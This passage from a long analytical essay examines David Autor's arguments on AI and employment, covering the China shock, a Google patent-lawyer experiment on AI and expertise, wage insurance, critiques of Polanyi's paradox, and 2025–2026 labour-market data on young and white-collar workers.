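Autor concludes that the speed of job loss matters a great deal. He told Mounk that labour-intensive factories would have closed anyway over a couple of decades, and that workers could have adjusted to that more easily. He also doubts the standard assumption that the winners from trade can compensate the losers, because a cheque doesn't restore status or a sense of purpose. He cites research by Amy Finkelstein linking manufacturing job losses in this period to higher mortality among non-elderly men, a link she did not find for other job losses. Since then Congress has stopped funding Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for workers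 who lose jobs to imports. Autor said no when asked whether politicians had learned anything.

Autor expects AI to resemble the China shock in speed, at least in some occupations. He says medical transcriptionists have almost disappeared and translation has changed very quickly. But he doubts that AI will devastate whole towns, because the affected workers live all over the country and AI mostly replaces particular tasks and occupations, not entire industries. He compares this to the decline of clerical work, which eliminated millions of jobs but never became known as a "clerical shock" because those jobs weren't concentrated in one place. AI will also make many firms more productive, whereas Chinese competition only hurt American manufacturers.

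Others are less sure. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees possible similarities, and that Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University has coined "wired belt" by analogy with the rust belt. The differences Autor describes are real, but they help towns and employers more than the people who lose their jobs. Autor says that firms that gain from AI may still lay off workers. Scattered losses are also easier for politicians to ignore, and the displaced clerks he mentions never had a programme of their own.

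### The patent-lawyer experiment

If machines do the simple work, beginners may lose the practice that used to make them experts. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms. The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers an AI writing tool for three months, while the other 43 worked without one. The trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, lists skill acquisition among the planned measurements, so the researchers did not add the question after seeing the results.

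The lawyers drafted part of a patent application for an invented product after about 10 days and again after about 90. Attorneys at a separate firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that the lawyers with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it on the first draft and 0.38 higher on the second. A standard deviation here measures the spread of scores among the lawyers without AI. By Google's conversion, 0.34 equals about ten places in a ranking of a hundred.

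In the final exercise, both groups corrected a draft full of deliberate errors without AI. Junghwan Park (2026) reports in the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* that lawyers with at least seven years' experience who had been using the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than similar lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, although their drafts had improved more than the seniors' when they had AI to help. Autor and Tanya Rodchenko explain in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* that the juniors' unaided scores also became more spread out, with more strong results and more weak ones.

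Autor described AI to Lichtenberg as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. Only 24 juniors completed the unaided test, 7 of them in the group without AI. In a simple comparison of 17 people with 7, the margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors without the experiment detecting it. The same rough calculation gives a margin of about 0.5 for the seniors, slightly more than their measured gain, although adjusting for differences between lawyers could narrow both margins. Three months is also a short time to learn a profession that takes years. The finding that lawyers drafted better with AI is firmer.

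Google built the tool, conducted the study, paid the direct costs and employs all six of Autor's co-authors. The law firms draft patents for Google, and Autor is a visiting fellow there. Google's representatives described the paper to Lichtenberg as independent research that Autor did as part of his fellowship. The random assignment and outside graders protect against some kinds of bias, and the finding about juniors does little to promote the product. A replication by people with no stake in the tool would still be valuable.

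### Distribution and democracy without work

Most people live by selling their labour, which earns an income because it is scarce. Autor doesn't expect machines to make human labour superfluous, but he wrote in 2015 that if they did, society would have vast wealth and a serious problem deciding who owns it. At the time he thought scarcity would remain the bigger problem, and he quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1966 had dismissed automation as a "bogeyman".

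Autor is more pessimistic in his more recent interviews. He told *Issues in Science and Technology* that the labour market spreads income fairly evenly because each person owns only their own labour, whereas a few people own most of the capital. He also thinks that democracy depends on work. Working people pay taxes and make things, so others accept their claims to pensions, schools and security. If a handful of companies produced everything, their owners could ask what right everyone else had to a share. Autor calls a world of idle, well-fed people, as in the film *WALL-E*, the good scenario, but he thinks it much more likely that a few people would control the resources.

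This political judgment is in some tension with Autor's explanation of why people won't be replaced almost completely, as horses were by engines. One of his reasons is that people can vote. If losing their work would also weaken their political standing, the vote may fail to protect them when they need it most. Voters have kept generous pensions for people who no longer work, but Autor replies that Americans think retired people have earned them.

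Autor recommends wage insurance for people who lose a job and have to take a worse one. Suppose a worker earning $25 an hour loses her job and accepts another at $15. The insurance pays half the $10 difference, which brings her to $20 an hour. He says a version for workers displaced by trade got people back to work quickly and more than paid for itself. He would like to try it for anyone who loses a job involuntarily, whether the cause is trade, technology or something else.

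Autor gives the cap on payments as $5,000 over up to two years, which at $5 an hour would run out after 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of full-time work. The $5,000 figure appears to be too low. The most recent federal rules allowed up to $10,000 over two years, though only for workers aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in the new job. Even $10,000 would last this worker only 50 weeks, while her pay might stay $10 an hour lower for the rest of her career. Wage insurance makes a fall in income more gradual, but it can't help someone who finds no job.

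For the longer term, Autor favours giving every child some capital at birth, sometimes called universal basic wealth. He prefers it to a universal basic income, which he thinks would solve few problems and create others. If wages fell and profits rose, people who owned shares would recover some of what they lost as workers, and they would have a say in how companies used their capital. He thinks there are about 20 years to build up these holdings.

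He doesn't say how large the grant should be. At a 5 percent return after inflation, $10,000 would grow to about $26,500 in 20 years and then yield roughly $1,300 a year. That would be a useful hedge against lower wages, but replacing wages would take a grant many times larger. A grant at birth would also not help a translator who is 45 now.

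## Has generative AI weakened his case?

Autor makes a technical claim, that machines struggle with tasks whose rules nobody can state, and an economic one, that people stay in demand as machines take over more tasks. Generative AI, which learns from huge numbers of examples to produce text, images and code, has refuted much of the technical claim. Employment figures fit the economic claim better, although young people starting office careers are having a harder time.

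### Polanyi's paradox and two ways round it

Autor named the paradox after the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), Autor gave developing a hypothesis and organising a closet as examples of tasks people understand only tacitly, and wrote that computers were often less sophisticated at such tasks than preschool children. In 2015 he added breaking an egg over a mixing bowl, recognising a bird species from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph.

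Autor never called the barrier permanent, and his 2015 paper describes two ways round it. One is to simplify a machine's surroundings so that the machine doesn't need to be flexible. Robots install windscreens on an assembly line, but technicians replace broken ones, because removing the old glass and preparing the frame take more adaptability. In Amazon's warehouses, robots carried shelves across a level floor and people picked the goods off them. Autor thought Google's self-driving car worked in a similar way, and called it "somewhat akin to a train running on invisible tracks." It compared what its sensors detected with maps that people had painstakingly prepared, and a human driver had to take over when it met an unexpected detour.

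The other way is machine learning. Autor's example was recognising a chair. A rule that requires a back and arms excludes some chairs, but dropping the requirement lets in small tables. A learning system instead uses many labelled pictures to find which features tend to go with the label. Autor found the results "uncannily accurate at times; typically only so-so; and occasionally unfathomable". He also called the systems of the time prototypes, and reported that some researchers expected them to match or exceed people as data and computing power grew.

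Those researchers were right about most of his examples. Phone apps identify birds, and language models write persuasive paragraphs. In the patent-lawyer experiment, AI improved drafts that were graded partly on strategic ambiguity, which is hard to reduce to rules. AI models propose hypotheses and find mathematical proofs, though people still choose most of the questions. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several US cities, but they still use detailed maps and stay within areas their operators have prepared, so Autor's comparison with a train is still partly right. Automation has made the least progress on breaking eggs and organizing closets, because few robots can work in an ordinary home.

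### Susskind's critique

Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, saw the problem well before language models became popular. In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018), he lists tasks that Autor and his co-authors had wrongly thought machines could not readily do. They include driving, identifying birds, legal writing, medical diagnosis and waiting at tables. Some of these examples are weaker than others. The restaurant tablets he mentions let customers order and pay but don't bring the food, and he acknowledges in a footnote that the early driverless cars had a low level of autonomy.

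His main contribution was to explain why the forecasts had failed. Autor argued that machine learning works by inferring the tacit rules people follow. Susskind replied that machines often find different rules. Researchers at Stanford built a system that identified skin cancer from photographs as accurately as dermatologists. It looked for patterns in 129,450 past cases, and those patterns need not resemble a doctor's reasoning. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, winning one game with a move that experts had considered awful. A later version learned only by playing against itself for three days. If a machine doesn't have to work the way people do, people's inability to explain their methods is a poor guide to what it can do.

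Susskind proposed asking whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do it by following some routine, whether or not people do it that way. This is correct but nearly circular, since it amounts to asking whether a machine could do the task. Autor's rule failed for machine learning, but it predicted which jobs conventional software would threaten, and it was right about clerical work. Susskind also keeps the other half of Autor's scheme, in which machines raise the value of the tasks they can't do. But he argues that fewer such tasks will remain, so displaced workers will have less work to move into than economists had assumed.

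### What Autor changed and what he kept

Six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Autor (2022) conceded in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* that AI overturns the rule that computers can do only what people explicitly understand. The paper's subtitle describes a shift "from unbridled enthusiasm to qualified optimism to vast uncertainty", and he found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could. He also rejected the common defence that AI lacks the context to make important decisions, arguing that people often make those decisions badly. In his view, Polanyi's paradox had survived in a new form, in which machines have tacit knowledge that they cannot explain to people.

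He kept the economic conclusion. He was certain that new tasks for people would emerge, because new technology had always created them, and he did not expect labour to stop being scarce. But he still relied on a technical assumption too, that artificial general intelligence was decades away, if it ever came, and that people would therefore keep their advantage in creativity, judgment, communication and forming hypotheses. He said that the most advanced AI could not draw general conclusions from a few examples. This part of the review has aged badly, because language models now do much of what he listed.

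Other parts of his case have held up better. Autor doubted that AI would quickly reach low-paid service work, because robots would improve more slowly than software, low wages give firms little reason to buy robots, and customers often want to deal with a person. He thought AI might take over the main tasks of people with a bachelor's degree but no postgraduate training. He also recognised, as Korinek does, that employment can hold steady while wages fall, so the number of jobs only partly tests his case.

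In a 2024 essay for the magazine Noema, Autor argued that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting more people do work that now requires scarce experts. He told Issues in Science and Technology that better tools could, for example, allow nurses and X-ray technicians to provide more skilled care. He presents this as an opportunity that depends on policy, and he expects people to realise only part of it.

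Autor's main fear is now that expertise will lose its value. He said in the same interview that a shortage of jobs did not worry him because "we're running out of workers." In October 2026 he told Lichtenberg that the danger from AI was the loss of specialties, not a large net loss of jobs.

Autor's conclusion about total employment has changed much less than his reasons for it. In 2015 he could point to a large set of tasks that machines couldn't do. He now relies more on new work appearing and on people continuing to value human judgment. New work has appeared in the past, but as Korinek objected, that doesn't guarantee it will keep appearing. Autor's case therefore depends more on the employment figures than it did before.

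### Amodei's warning and the unemployment rate

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known recent forecast of widespread job losses. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

Some technology leaders have since become less alarming. The Wall Street Journal's *Big Tech Has Suddenly Flipped on the AI Jobs Wipeout Scenario* (2026) linked the change to worsening public opinion of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that he expected more displacement by now than has occurred, as Fairlie and Wu (2026) note in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. Companies have an obvious reason to sound reassuring when the public dislikes their product, so Altman's admission that he guessed wrong is more informative than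 the general change in tone.

Unemployment has stayed low. Economists surveyed by Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, put the US rate at about 4.3 percent for July 2026 and expected it to be about 4.4 percent in both December and June 2027. Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) reported in September that the latest official figures showed no surge in job losses from AI. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so he could still be right, but the rate would have to more than double to reach the bottom of his range. His claim about entry-level office jobs needs a separate test, because the number of those jobs could fall sharply without much effect on the national rate.

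### Young workers and new graduates

Payroll records provide the best evidence that AI is already affecting beginners. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used anonymised data from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare employment by age and by occupational exposure to AI. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. They adjusted for events that affect a whole firm, so a bad year at one employer would not produce this result. A year later, the same economists reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the gap had widened to 19 percent.

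A relative decline can look larger than the actual job loss. If youth employment started at 100 in both groups and rose to 110 in less exposed occupations, a 19 percent gap would leave it at about 89 in the exposed ones, a loss of 11. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows that older workers did better, with employment holding steady or growing in the two exposed occupations it examines, including customer service. According to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*, the payroll sample covered 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations.

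Autor said "the evidence is inconclusive" in the February 2026 round table that Wladawsky-Berger summarises, where he named tariffs and interest rates as other possible reasons for weak hiring. He has also pointed out that employment of software developers peaked in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Adjusting for firm-wide events doesn't fully rule out such other causes, because a firm facing higher interest rates may stop hiring junior programmers while keeping everyone else. But he made both points before the Stanford economists published their revised figures. A shock from 2022 should have faded by 2026, but the gap has kept growing, which makes AI a more likely cause than it seemed a year ago.

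Fairlie and Wu looked for the same problem among new graduates and didn't find it. Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the graduates of 2026 might face their highest unemployment in years, even without a recession. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They focused on June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is normally almost two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

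They compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. They then checked whether recent graduates had fared worse than older graduates or than young people without degrees, since a general slowdown would have affected those groups too. The official unemployment rate counts only people who have recently looked for work, so they also tried a broader measure that included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher on this measure. They found no statistically significant rise in 2026 on either measure. Their only worrying result was some evidence that unemployment had risen more in occupations that people can do remotely.

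The two studies may be compatible. The Stanford economists counted jobs in particular occupations, whereas Fairlie and Wu counted people without any job. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead would contribute to a fall in programming employment but not to joblessness. That would fit Autor's view that displaced people usually find work, but worse work. But neither study follows individuals from one job to another, so this is only a plausible explanation. Fairlie and Wu could also have missed a modest rise in joblessness, because a household survey includes few recent graduates in any month.

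### The occupational mix and the missing office jobs

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, examined whether the mix of occupations changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Its researchers reasoned in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in the occupations most at risk would fall. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reported that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI was widespread at work. Measures of exposure to AI showed no connection with employment or unemployment.

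The lab's analysis as of June 2026 reached much the same result, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*. The early effect of AI was somewhat sharper than that of computers in the 1980s or the internet in the 1990s, but there was no major break. Computers went on to eliminate millions of clerical jobs over several decades, however, so the comparison with them is only partly reassuring. An analysis of the whole workforce can also miss a decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in a few occupations.

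Hiring figures show more strain than unemployment figures do. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a November study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, roughly 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The researchers wrote that employers weren't laying off the missing workers, who were "not being hired in the first place."

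Only about 700,000 of the 1.5 million jobs existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The rest would have appeared if the old trend had continued, which is a guess about what would have happened without AI. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. They found that in industries where AI is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average, while in the wider economy it barely changed. This is the direction Amodei predicted, but the drop is far smaller than a loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

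While white-collar employment fell by 700,000, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Semafor cites a Wall Street Journal report of very strong demand for workers without college degrees, and an estimate by The Economist that AI has created a million US jobs. So far this is close to what Autor expected, with total employment rising while particular groups lose out. But conventional computers mostly hurt people without degrees, whereas the people now struggling are graduates starting office careers, which Autor suggested in 2022 might happen.

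### What economists expect

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists about AI and work. Eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and two a gain, according to Bharat Chandar in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. Chandar, who co-wrote the Stanford payroll study, predicted a loss, as did Daron Acemoglu, Rebecca Henderson, Pascual Restrepo and Justin Wolfers.

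The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026) confirms that Autor took part. He was not among the five panellists who expected a net loss, so he must have expected no net change or a gain, unless he was the one panellist missing from the count. No net change would best fit his other statements.

The panel was less divided about mass joblessness than the count suggests. Chandar was thinking about the next 50 years or so, though the question did not specify a period. He expects AI to make people so much richer that many will choose not to work, especially if they own shares or receive payments from the government. Higher wages encourage people to work more, but income from capital does not. He thinks it unlikely that most people will be unable to find a job. His forecast therefore conflicts with Autor's belief that people will keep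 wanting more things to buy, but much less with Autor's belief that there will be work for those who want it. Chandar also suspects that many who answered "no change" meant a small or very uncertain change.

Other surveys show how unsure economists are. In the Indeed survey, 52 percent thought AI would be at least a mild drag on US employment over the next year, 35 percent expected a net gain and 13 percent expected no effect. In 2014, Autor reported that 88 percent of leading economists polled by the University of Chicago's business school agreed that automation had not reduced US employment in the past. When the school asked US economists in May 2026 whether AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years, almost two-thirds, weighted by confidence, said they were uncertain, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will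 Do to the Job Market*.
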